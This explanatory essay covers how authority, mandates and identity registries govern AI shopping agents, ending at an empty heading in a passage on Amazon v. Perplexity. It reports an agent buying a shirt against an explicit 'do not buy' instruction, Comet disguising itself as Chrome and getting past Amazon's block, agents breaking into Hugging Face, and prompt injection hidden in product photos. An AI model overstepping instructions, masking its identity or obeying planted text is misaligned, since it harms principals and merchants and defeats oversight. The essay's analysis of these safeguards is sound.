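# Institutional governance and transaction-level controls for AI agents: which layer decides what agents may do

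## What it means for an agent to be permitted to act

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through software tools, in repeated steps, toward a goal that someone set. For example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot would only suggest. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and its provider is the company that supplies the agent or the model inside it. Agents now spend their principals' money in ordinary shops. Meta's Muse, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok can all handle a purchase from finding the product to paying for it.

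The sums that agents spend are still small. The payment company Stripe recorded $20 million in orders placed by agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, as Landymore reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in total over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was roughly one dollar in 2,000. But *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which counts orders across the fraud-prevention company Forter's own network of merchants, reports that agent orders have grown to 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season.

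Some of these purchases run over protocols, which are shared technical specifications that let agents and services from different makers exchange messages, permissions or payments. The Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of one such protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in March 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent between agents, describes A2A as standardising how one agent advertises its capabilities and authenticates another. OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol similarly standardises how a store hands its checkout to an agent.

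But an agent can also buy without a checkout protocol, by filling in the forms on a store's ordinary web pages as a shopper would. On Forter's network, agents placed 80% of their orders this way in the week of 23 November 2026, up from 15% in early September. Muse, which shops through store pages, arrived between those dates and placed about half of the late-November orders. A safeguard that exists only inside a checkout protocol would have missed four in five of that week's agent orders, though these figures come from only one company's network.

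An institution is a lasting body or set of rules that assigns roles, makes and changes rules, settles disputes and imposes consequences. Courts, regulators, firms, standards bodies and marketplaces that enforce their terms are all institutions. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, call a population of agents a society only if it has something close to this. Agents that bargain across the open internet through improvised channels, with no common norms and no way to settle disputes, do not meet that condition, however often they interact. A platform provides the missing structure if it specifies how agents interact and penalises manipulation. A protocol can therefore be part of an institution, which makes the line between protocols and institutions less clear than their definitions suggest.

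### Ability, permission and authority

"The agent may buy the ticket" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the agent has the technical ability to buy it, with working card details and a checkout page it can operate. It can mean that the agent has permission because some rule allows the purchase, whether the principal's instructions, the airline's terms or a statute. Or it can mean that the agent has authority, the recognised power to bind someone or to grant permissions to others, so the principal owes the fare if the agent buys.

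A clerk in a firm's purchasing office is physically able to sign a supply contract. But if the firm reserves such contracts to its purchasing director, the clerk's signature does not commit the firm, although courts sometimes hold a firm to what an employee appeared free to do. If the board has told the director to ask before signing anything above €50,000, and the director signs for €80,000 without asking, the director has broken a rule and may lose the job. The contract will usually still stand, because the supplier dealt with the person whose signature commits the firm.

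Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalised what they called institutionalised power in a 1996 paper. Artikis and Sergot's *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* explains the central idea, which is that under an institution's rules one act counts as another. Raising a hand counts as a bid at an auction, and sending a letter with certain wording counts as making an offer. The rules give this power to designated agents, often only while they act in a particular role, and the same act by anyone else has no such effect.

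Jones and Sergot borrowed this example from the logician David Makinson. A church forbids its priests to marry a couple of mixed religion unless both promise to bring up their children in the faith. A priest who performs the ceremony without that promise has disobeyed and may face a penalty, but the couple is still married. Jones and Sergot added the remaining case, in which a priest is too ill to perform the ceremony and so still has the power to marry people but not the ability.

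Powers of this sort are common. Jones, Artikis and Pitt, in *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, mention validating wills and appointing people to roles that carry further powers. Some powers concern the rules themselves. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on formal models of institutions, explains that a vote changes a rule only because other rules make voting count as changing it.

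Jones and colleagues also complain that computer scientists oversimplify these ideas for convenience. They cite role-based access control, a standard way of managing who can open what on a computer system. Its designers start with permissions attached to job functions and soon add qualifications and responsibilities, without working out what a role is. This matters for AI agents because a "permission" in software usually describes what an agent is able to do, in the sense that the server will accept its request. It doesn't establish whether anyone with the authority to allow the request did so.

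Artikis and Sergot applied the three notions to an online purchase in 2008, using a variant of NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. A consumer asks for a quote, the merchant gives one and the consumer accepts. The merchant then sends the goods to a trusted intermediary, and the consumer sends it a payment order. The intermediary transfers the money and releases the goods. Artikis and Sergot wrote rules for this exchange in the Event Calculus, a logic of events and their effects. From those rules, a program can compute, at any moment, what each party is able to do, has the power to do and is permitted to do.

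In one version of the rules, any merchant has the power to quote to any consumer but has permission for only ten unsolicited quotes to each. An eleventh breaks the rules but is still valid, so the consumer can accept it and form a contract, and the merchant pays a fine. In a stricter version, the merchant has the power to quote only on request. An unsolicited quote then breaks no rule but has no effect, because the same message now counts as an advertisement, which nobody can accept.

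In their sample run, an agent accepts a quote of 23 for a book it cannot afford. The rules forbid the agent from accepting, but it has the power to do so, and its acceptance creates a contract. The agent tries to resign as a consumer and fails because it still has an obligation to pay. It then sends 13 instead of 23. When the deadline passes, it loses the consumer role, and with it the power to buy anything.

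In the United States, some of what agents do is already legally binding. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the states, contracts formed by electronic agents bind the human principal, even if the principal doesn't know about them. *Anumati* concludes from this that a principal's exposure can grow unnoticed when a service changes its terms and the agent keeps acting under the old ones.

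### Preventing a violation or punishing it

A designer can uphold a rule by making violations impossible or by attaching consequences to them. Researchers on multi-agent systems (systems in which several independent programs interact) call the first approach regimentation. They use several names for the second. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) uses the term "enforcement", while *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) uses "regulated" enforcement, in which sanctions can reward compliance as well as punish violations.

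*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) formalizes the difference between regimentation and sanctioning by modeling each possible history of a system as a path through its states. A norm defines the set of paths that violate it. Regimentation removes those paths. Sanctioning keeps them but adds a proposition that becomes true whenever a violation occurs, and the penalty applies when that proposition is true.

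Making forbidden actions impossible is surely better in some cases, but it reduces agents' autonomy. A $200 cap inside the payment system would stop an agent from buying the last seat home for $210. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* adds that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible, and that it is sometimes preferable to let agents decide flexibly whether to comply. Artikis and Sergot also object that a rigid system may discourage agents from joining, and that the barrier can itself be faulty, which leaves a designer who relies on it alone unprepared when it fails. They conclude that a system has to provide for violations and sanctions, whatever barriers it also has.

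Sanctions work only if someone notices the violation and the violator has something to lose. In the NetBill example, the fine has no effect on a merchant with an empty account, so Artikis and Sergot add a suspension. After sending 100 unsolicited quotes to one consumer, the merchant loses the power to quote. It can still send messages, but none of them counts as a quote.

The second weak point is worse with AI agents, because an agent typically has no money of its own and its operator can start another copy under a new name. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reputation systems depend on persistent identity, since an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new one. A sanction can deter only if it reaches a person or company behind the agent.

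### Agent infrastructure

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent infrastructure" for the tools that could supply that route. It defines them as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that are meant to mediate and influence how agents interact with their environments and what effects they have there. Their three functions are to attribute actions and other information to particular agents, users or other actors, to shape agents' interactions, and to detect and remedy harmful actions. Much of this infrastructure consists of transaction-level controls, the mechanisms that identify, limit, check or record a single exchange.

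The word "external" does most of the work in that definition. Most research on making agents safe changes the agent itself, through training or prompting, and Chan and colleagues compare this with driver training. Infrastructure corresponds to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. (Their list happens to mix the two ways of upholding a rule. A roundabout makes it very hard to drive straight through a junction at speed, whereas a camera lets the driver speed and a fine follows.)

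Making agents better behaved does not by itself make anyone accountable for what they do. The Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who instructs an agent to do something illegal. Alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers or users intend, might make the agent more likely to refuse, but it doesn't assure the other party to the deal that any human will answer for the act if the agent goes ahead. A shop that deals with a stranger's agent cannot inspect how the provider trained it, and cannot sue the model, however good it is. In the agent-run company that Chan and colleagues imagine, each agent therefore has at least one human who "can answer for the agent's actions", and those who deal with the company, or a mediator, can learn who that is.

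Their proposals include rollbacks, which are mechanisms for voiding or undoing what an agent has done. In a footnote, they say that the conditions under which a decision should be undone are a separate question, and that the mechanism merely provides flexibility. A rollback gives someone the ability to reverse a purchase, but it does not settle who has the authority to order the reversal, or on what grounds.

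### Two views of where the deciding happens

On one view, there is a general division of labour in which protocols and other transaction-level controls make each exchange safer, while institutions decide what agents may do, who holds authority over them and who answers for harm. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) applies this view to A2A and to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects models to outside tools. Both protocols define how agents communicate, but the paper argues that they are "architecturally silent" on who holds authority over an agent's scope of action, when the agent may use the capabilities it has received, and who is accountable when it causes harm. The paper proposes its own governance system, NetX, to sit above those protocols, so its argument that they leave a gap also helps promote its product. NetX is itself partly software, since it enforces its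 authority structure through contracts on a blockchain.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* groups its safeguards in a similar way. The agreement layer includes standards of conduct, named arbitrators and cancellation periods. The infrastructure layer includes mechanisms for making promises binding, reputation records, and cryptographic proofs that let an agent show, for example, that it has enough money without revealing its balance. The paper acknowledges that arbitration and cancellation work only at human speed.

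The rival view is that well-built technical controls can decide what an agent may do. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical public registry, kept by a third party, that links each agent to someone responsible and records the agent's permissions. An entry might let an agent trade one class of asset but not another, commit its company to obligations of up to $10,000, and act until a set date. The other party's software would check the entry in real time, and a transaction outside those permissions would fail to verify, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. Today a supplier unsure whether a person can bind a company has to wonder about operating agreements and private instructions. With the registry, a supplier dealing with an agent would not have to.

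*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a similar check inside an organisation. Before a transaction commits, the system looks up the agent's authority in the same record that governs human delegates, and only then issues a single-use credential.

If such systems worked completely, ability, permission and authority would coincide. An agent could do only what the rules allow, and whatever it did would bind its principal. On the first view, someone with standing would still have to enter the $10,000 in the registry, and someone would have to hear complaints that the figure was wrong. On the second view, the parties fix these settings in advance, and the software governs each exchange from then on.

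## How an agent shows whom it acts for and what it may do

Software can hold an agent to a limit only if the company that runs the software receives the limit. In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money can anyone prove you authorised it* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, gives an example in which the company never receives it. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent finds one and orders it.

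In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), 56% of consumers said they would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let one authorise a payment.

### Three accurate records

The user disputes the charge, and each company checks its records. The retailer has an order placed through the user's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task.

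The provider's record contains the words "do not buy", but it shows only that the user gave that instruction at some point. The same user could have started another task that afternoon that did allow a purchase, used a different company's agent, or placed the order by hand. To rule those out, someone has to establish that this agent placed the order for this person as part of the task that included that instruction.

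The companies' labels may not match either. Luitel notes that the retailer may recognise the provider but not which of its agents placed the order, while the payment service may know the same customer under a different label. Luitel met this problem in doctoral research that followed organisations through years of data-breach records, where a changed identifier split one organisation's history into several incomplete ones. Even if investigators match every label and find the transaction, they still need evidence that the user authorised it.

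### The token that outlives the instruction

The retailer could not have known about the restriction when it took the order. Many websites let outside software into a customer's account through OAuth, a standard protocol for granting access without sharing a password. The customer signs in to the site and approves the access. The site then issues an access token, a piece of data that the software sends with later requests.

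The token describes a continuing relationship between an application and an account, and the user may have approved it weeks before asking about the shirt. If it covers checkout, the agent can still use it to buy. Shorter-lived tokens would not fix this, because the application may be able to obtain a new one under the same approval. The instruction not to buy stays with the provider, so the retailer's server treats the valid token as permission and completes the sale.

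Luitel proposes sending the limits along with the request. The provider would sign a record linking the user's account, the agent and the task, and would translate the user's words into limits that other companies' software can check. For the shirt, these would be 15 minutes of searching, no purchase, and no passing of authority to buy to another agent. The user would approve the limits before the agent started, and the retailer would check any order against them.

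Each company would also store a reference unique to the task, like the trace identifiers engineers use to follow one operation through several systems. The reference would contain no name or account number. It would grant no authority by itself, so the provider would have to include it in the signed record. Luitel adds that even a random reference can reveal a person's activity across services and should therefore be short-lived and visible only to the companies involved.

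### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) supplies some of these parts for purchases. Its central object is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a principal asked an agent to do and the limits on that request. The signature lets other people confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it since.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent buys, and the agent gives it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the agent pays, and it goes to the credential provider (the wallet or similar service that holds the user's payment details), the merchant's payment processor and sometimes the card network. Because the mandates are separate, the merchant doesn't need the user's card details and the payment companies don't need the list of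 items.

Each type can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase that the agent has yet to choose, and a closed one approves a particular basket at a particular price. (Older descriptions mention intent, cart and payment mandates. FARIGATE, whose software checks AP2 mandates, warns in its documentation that version 0.2 works differently.)

| Mandate | Main contents | Who signs it | Who checks it |
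|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable merchants, products and quantities; the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider after the user consents | Merchant |
| Closed checkout | The merchant's signed description of one basket, and a hash of it | The user or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on price, payee, payment method, dates or total budget; the agent's public key | The user, or the agent's provider after the user consents | Credential provider, network, payment processor |
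| Closed payment | Payee, amount, payment method, and the same hash | The user or provider if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, network, payment processor |

A user who is present at checkout approves the closed mandates directly. If the user wants the agent to buy shoes whenever the price falls below $100, they sign open mandates and leave, and the agent later signs closed ones with its own private key. The open mandate contains the matching public key, so a thief who steals the mandate but not the private key can't use it.

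AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a worked example in which a user wants a pair of gold trainers. The open mandates specify one product and one merchant, cap the price at $200 and expire after an hour. The agent signs closed mandates for a $199 pair within 20 seconds.

A hash links the documents. It is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The merchant signs a description of the basket, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that description. If someone tries to use the payment mandate for a different basket, the hashes don't match and the payment fails.

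AP2 assumes that nobody can currently prevent prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or in a message takes control of a language model. It therefore treats every language model in the exchange as a possible attacker, including the user's own agent. Ordinary deterministic code must do all the checks, and the user gives consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.

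Somebody still has to vouch for the user's consent, and AP2 allows two arrangements. In one, an issuer the merchant trusts, such as a bank, gives the user a credential in advance, and the user approves mandates with it. In the other, the agent's provider shows the user the mandate and signs it with the provider's own key. Relying on the provider is simpler, but each merchant has to decide which providers to trust. The evidence is also weaker in a dispute like the one over the shirt, because the proof of consent would come from a company with a stake in the outcome.

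### Limits for one task

A merchant that receives an open checkout mandate has to compare the basket with it. Suppose the mandate contains several requirements, where requirement *i* asks for *q<sub>i</sub>* units from a list of acceptable products, and the basket contains *c<sub>j</sub>* units of product *j*. Let *x<sub>ij</sub>* be the number of units of product *j* that the merchant counts towards requirement *i*, which must be zero if *j* is not on that requirement's list. The basket passes only if some choice of whole numbers satisfies

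Σ<sub>j</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>* = *q<sub>i</sub>* for every requirement, and Σ<sub>i</sub> *x<sub>ij</sub>* = *c<sub>j</sub>* for every product.

The first equation ensures that nothing is missing, and the second that nothing is extra. If the user asks for one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks, the agent can buy the socks with either the red shoes or the blue ones. It can't buy both pairs of shoes or add a phone case.

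This check is strict, but it works on product identifiers, so the standard limits can't express a general request like "a shirt". The agent could list every acceptable shirt by its identifier, or it could leave out the product list and rely on the price cap, but then a $29 toaster would also pass. For vague requests, AP2 lets the merchant call the user back to confirm.

The agent also drafts the mandate, so a misreading of the user's words can end up in the signed limits. The only safeguard at that point is that the user reads the screen before approving. Luitel proposes that the provider also keep the original request, so that investigators can compare it with the resulting rule.

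Many sensible instructions have no standard field. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, observes that agents' permissions still centre on price, timing and product details, and gives "nothing nonrefundable without asking me" as an example of what a fuller mandate would include. AP2 lets companies define new kinds of limit, and a merchant whose software doesn't recognise one must treat it as failed. This is the safer default, because the sale stops or goes back to the user, but it makes a "refundable only" limit useful for unattended shopping only at merchants that support it.

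### Passing authority down a chain

An agent may hand part of a job to another agent, perhaps one that specialises in comparing prices. Attenuation is the rule that an agent can pass on no more authority than it received. If scope(*a*) is the set of actions that agent *a* may take, the rule is

scope(child) ⊆ scope(parent).

Each agent's scope then stays within that of the agent above it, and so within what the principal granted, however long the chain. The shirt instruction allowed searching but not buying, so under attenuation no agent further down could have gained the right to buy.

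Under *Agent Passport System (APS)*, a draft protocol (Pidlisnyi, 2026), a delegation must not widen any of seven properties: scope, spend, depth, time, reputation, values and reversibility. So a parent agent that may spend $30 until Friday cannot authorise a child to spend $20 until Saturday, because the child's authority would outlast the parent's even though the amount is smaller.

The subset rule applies to each child separately, so it allows a parent with $30 to give two children $30 each. Together, the children could then spend $60. To prevent this, either the parent must divide the money or someone must keep a running total. AP2 has a budget limit for mandates that an agent uses repeatedly. Whoever checks the limit adds up the earlier payments and refuses any new payment that would take the total over the maximum.

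A running total works only if every payment is counted in the same place. EMVCo (2026), the body that manages the technical specifications for payment cards, has proposed a shared service for card payments, intended particularly for recurring purchases and cumulative budgets. Under its draft framework, companies would register what a consumer authorised and look it up before, during and after a transaction. The drawback is that a signed mandate, which a merchant could otherwise check without contacting anyone, would depend on a service that someone has to run permanently.

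Version 0.2 of AP2 doesn't yet cover these chains, though its designers say that one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another. The law firm Pinsent Masons warns that authority may be hard to establish afterwards when agents have delegated to one another. It advises retailers to address authority and liability for agents' purchases in their standard terms.

### Withdrawing a permission

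A user who changes their mind has to tell everyone who might still accept the mandate, because the signature remains valid and a merchant that checks only the signature and the limits will go ahead with the sale.

AP2 deals with this mainly by having mandates expire. Its documentation recommends giving a mandate the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. It also advises makers of shopping agents to let users manage their active mandates and to notify users of what the agent is doing. But it doesn't set out a procedure for telling merchants that a user has withdrawn a mandate.

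A one-hour expiry gives an agent enough time to buy a pair of trainers, but it is too short for watching for concert tickets or for AP2's example of a mandate that an agent can use monthly, up to 12 times. Long-lived mandates need a status record that merchants check before each sale. EMVCo's proposed service would store this kind of information, since it covers the whole life of a consumer's authorisation. If the service went down, each merchant would have to choose between refusing valid orders and risking orders made under mandates that users had cancelled.

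Under attenuation, an agent's scope must be a subset of its parent's, so if a parent's scope becomes empty, the scope of every agent below it must also become empty. In practice, the merchants dealing with the child agents still have to learn of the change.

### The shirt instruction as a mandate

In AP2, the instruction "find a shirt for less than $30, but do not buy it" correctly translates to signing no mandate, because AP2's mandates authorise purchases and browsing doesn't need one. Luitel's version would state "no purchase" explicitly, whereas under AP2 the lack of a mandate should have the same effect.

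Two companies could then have refused the sale. The agent would first have had to ask the credential provider for the means to pay, which the provider must not hand over until it receives a valid payment mandate. If the agent had obtained card details another way, the retailer would have had to refuse, because AP2 requires a valid checkout mandate before a retailer completes an order. The agent could have drafted mandates for the shirt and asked the user to approve them, but the user would have seen a request to buy something, on a screen the agent doesn't control, and could have declined.

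Suppose the user had instead said, "Buy one if it's under $30." The open payment mandate would contain a maximum of 2,999 cents and perhaps a list of acceptable shops. The open checkout mandate would list the identifiers of acceptable shirts, with a quantity of one. Both would contain the agent's public key and should expire soon, say that evening. A $34 shirt would then fail at the credential provider. A $25 pair of socks would pass there and fail at the retailer, which is the one that checks products. (Anyone writing this mandate should watch the units. AP2 defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but the example beside the definition gives 100.50.)

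AP2 also improves the evidence available in a dispute. The merchant returns a signed receipt for the checkout mandate, and the payment processor returns one for the payment mandate. An investigator can recompute the hashes to establish what the user approved and what each company saw. In the shirt case, the retailer would have no valid checkout mandate to produce, which answers the question that the three original records left open.

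However, the specification doesn't cover how long companies must keep this evidence or how investigators can obtain it. A dispute raised a year later could fail because the merchant has deleted its copy.

These refusals happen only at shops that use AP2, which is an optional extension of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a wider specification for shopping through agents. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension is active only when both the business and the agent's platform support it. Without it, a retailer would accept the old access token and sell the shirt. A retailer would also sell the shirt if the agent filled in its web pages as a human shopper does, which is how agents placed most of the orders that Forter counted.

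### Knowing whose agent it is

A mandate can show what a user approved without revealing much about the agent. AP2 leaves identifying agents to other protocols because its designers want the limits to work even when an agent is untrustworthy. That choice is reasonable when an agent is buying a shirt, but less so when it opens bank accounts or could cause harm unrelated to a payment.

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a system for tracing agents to the people responsible for them. It came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. They mention the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators eventually traced those agents to OpenAI, but a malicious operator who hid their involvement might be much harder to find.

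Their third-party registry resembles the one in *How to Count AIs*, but it gives each registered agent a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier" that doesn't reveal the principal. In web login systems, "pairwise" means that each service sees a different identifier for the same person, so two services can't use it to match their records. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a license plate, which means little to a passer-by, but someone with a good reason can ask the registry whose it is.

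The registry also holds an agent profile, which would contain:

- a "bill of materials", including the underlying models, the evaluations they have been through and the agent's provider;
- the identity of the principal;
- the scope of what the agent may do, and who approved it;
- further details that suit the setting, such as the agent's general aim.

The party dealing with the agent decides how much to check. A shop selling a shirt might not check the agent's identity, or might confirm only that it has an identifier. A bank asked to move a large sum might ask the registry for the agent's authorisation or the identity of its principal. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data and disclose it only after an agent has caused harm and under due process of law.

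This sensibly balances privacy against accountability and partly resolves a conflict with Luitel's plan. Luitel wants companies to share a reference so that investigators can join their records, but pairwise identifiers are meant to stop companies from joining records. The two can coexist if the shared reference lasts for only one task and the registry keeps the long-term link to a person.

But the checks are optional, and the people most worth tracing have the least reason to register. An unregistered agent loses access only to parties that require an identifier. The proposal would therefore have the most effect where the check is compulsory. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents could be required to provide more information before opening bank accounts, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials.

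A profile would have done little for the shirt buyer, for the same reason as the access token. The agent registers its authorisation in advance, so the profile might correctly show that the agent may buy clothes for this user, but it would not contain an instruction from that afternoon unless someone updated it for every task.

### Copied, forked and merged agents

A single registry entry can identify a person because there is only one of each person, but an agent's operator can clone it into identical copies, fork it into versions that then diverge, or merge it with another agent. Hadfield and colleagues say an identity system should track an agent's genealogy and authorisations over time, and should work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. They don't describe a mechanism for meeting these requirements.

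Cloning is a problem for mandates as well as registries. If an operator copies an agent along with its private key, both copies can sign, and a signature shows only that someone with the key was involved. Each copy could use the same $30 mandate at a different shop. AP2 requires the agent's deterministic code to wait for a rejection before it signs a second closed mandate under the same open one, but each copy runs that code separately, without a record of what the other has signed. That leaves credential providers, networks and payment processors, which may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to.

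Forks make it unclear when a changed agent becomes a new one. The bill of materials might list an evaluation that the agent passed before its operator gave it a different model and new tools. An operator who adjusts agents constantly would flood the registry if every change required a new entry, but without new entries the profile would gradually become inaccurate.

Suppose a household's shopping agent merges with a firm's purchasing agent. The merged agent could hold both keys and do anything either agent could do before, which is more than either principal granted. One workable rule would be that it acts under one mandate at a time, for one named principal. Even then, a registry that ties each agent to a single principal could not list both the household and the firm.

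Copying an agent weakens limits more than it weakens accountability. If every copy traces back to the same principal, someone harmed by a copy can find the principal without working out which copy did it. The $30 cap is harder to enforce, because that requires knowing how much all the copies have spent in total.

### Where the technical part ends

Hadfield and colleagues say their system needs no new law or government body and could begin with companies adopting existing and proposed standards. It would still need an operator to confirm that the named principal exists and has agreed to answer for the agent, and to deal with the entry when a company dissolves or a person dies.

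Someone also has to decide who may learn the real name behind a pseudonym. Requiring due process works well within one legal system, but it is less clear what that means when the shop, the user and the registry are in three different countries. Nobody will go to court to identify the buyer of a $30 shirt, either. Letting any merchant with a complaint see the name would be easier, but it would remove most of the privacy the pseudonym was meant to provide.

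The remaining decision is which claims count as proof. A merchant's software can verify that a provider's key signed a mandate, but not that the provider obtained the user's consent. AP2 relies on lists of trusted providers for this, and someone has to choose who goes on them. Merchants won't accept signatures from a provider left off the list, even though the signatures are mathematically valid.

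Companies are working together on parts of this through the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops sign-in standards. People from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its group on authentication for agents, and people from Visa and Mastercard chair its group on payments.

### Adoption in late 2026

Most of these mechanisms are still in draft. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop standards for purchases made by agents, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, puts the consumer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction into a single tamper-resistant record.

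EMVCo took comments on its framework until 30 September. No company has to adopt it, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments*. EMVCo may also work on "Know Your Agent" tools, which would identify the agent involved in a payment. Electronic Payments International reports that Visa and Mastercard already have frameworks for identifying agents and are trying to make them compatible through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank.

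Several competing designs are at an earlier stage. Pidlisnyi's passport system and *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), which covers how agents get access to online services, are both individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Both drafts expire in January 2027 unless renewed.

The US standards agency NIST published a draft concept paper on agents' identity and permissions in February 2026. Luitel notes that the project's first phase covers agents working inside organisations but not those from untrusted outside sources. This postpones work on consumers' shopping agents, although a Senate bill, the AI AGENT Act, would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for verifying what users have delegated.

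People are already buying things through agents. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that, according to Meta, shopping is the most common use of Muse and purchases average over $200. OpenAI has been more cautious with ChatGPT Wallet, which it launched in November 2026. The user has to approve every purchase, as Wagman notes, so OpenAI avoids the problem of proving what an absent user wanted.

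Merchants mostly can't see the user's instructions yet. According to Chargeflow, which sells software for handling payment disputes, most consent records still don't reach merchants automatically. Visa and Mastercard also classify disputes over agents' orders under their standard codes, so the evidence a merchant needs depends on what the cardholder says went wrong.

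## Who may let an agent into a website or shut it out

A shopper can sign a mandate for an agent, but the shop may still refuse to deal with that agent. Amazon v. Perplexity, a lawsuit filed in November 2025, is about such a refusal. Customers had let an agent from the AI company Perplexity into their Amazon accounts, and Amazon had told Perplexity to keep it out.

### How Comet's Assistant shops

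Comet is Perplexity's web browser. It runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user asks the Assistant to buy something on Amazon, this happens:

1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. A model on those servers works out what to do next and returns an instruction, such as clicking a button.
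4. The Assistant clicks the button, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.

The cycle repeats until the task is finished. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. They may also never receive the customer's password, because the Assistant works in a browser where the customer has already signed in. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that this depends on how Perplexity built Comet.

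### What Amazon objected to

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity, gives Amazon's account of the early dispute. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed, which could make returns difficult. It agreed to stop until the two companies reached terms. In August 2025, Amazon found Perplexity's agent, Comet, operating in its store without such terms and identifying itself as Google Chrome. Perplexity refused to label the agent, so Amazon blocked it. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got past the block.

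Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves so that it could monitor them and restrict those that caused problems. One of its worries was prompt injection. A seller could hide instructions in a product photo, for example, and an agent that followed them might order the wrong goods or post fake reviews. Educated Guesswork accepts that this is hard to prevent, since an agent has to read Amazon's pages and act on them. But it doubts that security alone explains why Amazon sued, because ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage.

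Amazon also said that Comet made shopping worse. According to Kaba, the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and it didn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. Retail Dive reports that Amazon has also complained that third-party agents in general often get prices and delivery estimates wrong. Amazon has a commercial reason to object as well, because sellers pay to appear high in its search results and an agent can ignore those advertisements.

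Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits Perplexity's 2024 service better than Comet. The 2024 service ordered through Perplexity's own accounts, so Perplexity stood between the shop and the customer, as a delivery app does. A Comet user orders from their own account, using software that Amazon objects to.

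Educated Guesswork supports Perplexity, arguing that a browser should serve its user, who may block advertisements, translate a page or change its colours without asking the site. It warns that if Amazon's argument succeeded, a site could ban ad blockers in its terms and then sue any browser company that built one in. The *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, also supports Perplexity, arguing that holding Perplexity liable would discourage journalism and research.

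The ad-blocker comparison has limits too. An ad blocker changes what one person sees, while a shopping agent places orders that the shop has to fulfil and perhaps refund. Amazon therefore has a better claim to know about the agent than about the ad blocker. It's less clear that this entitles Amazon to refuse every agent, including one that makes no more mistakes than a human customer does.

### The March injunction

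Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) lists what a company must prove in such a CFAA claim: that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or by exceeding it, that the defendant obtained information by doing so, and that the losses reached at least $5,000 within a year.

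In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She called the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win. Search Engine Journal reported that the order barred Comet's agent from password-protected Amazon accounts and required Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data it had collected.

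The main precedent was Facebook v. Power Ventures, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under this ruling a platform can revoke another company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company. If the company continues after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, its access is unauthorised. Under this rule, the customers' permission was not enough to authorise Comet's access.

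The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), and kept it on hold during Perplexity's appeal.

### Why the Ninth Circuit lifted it

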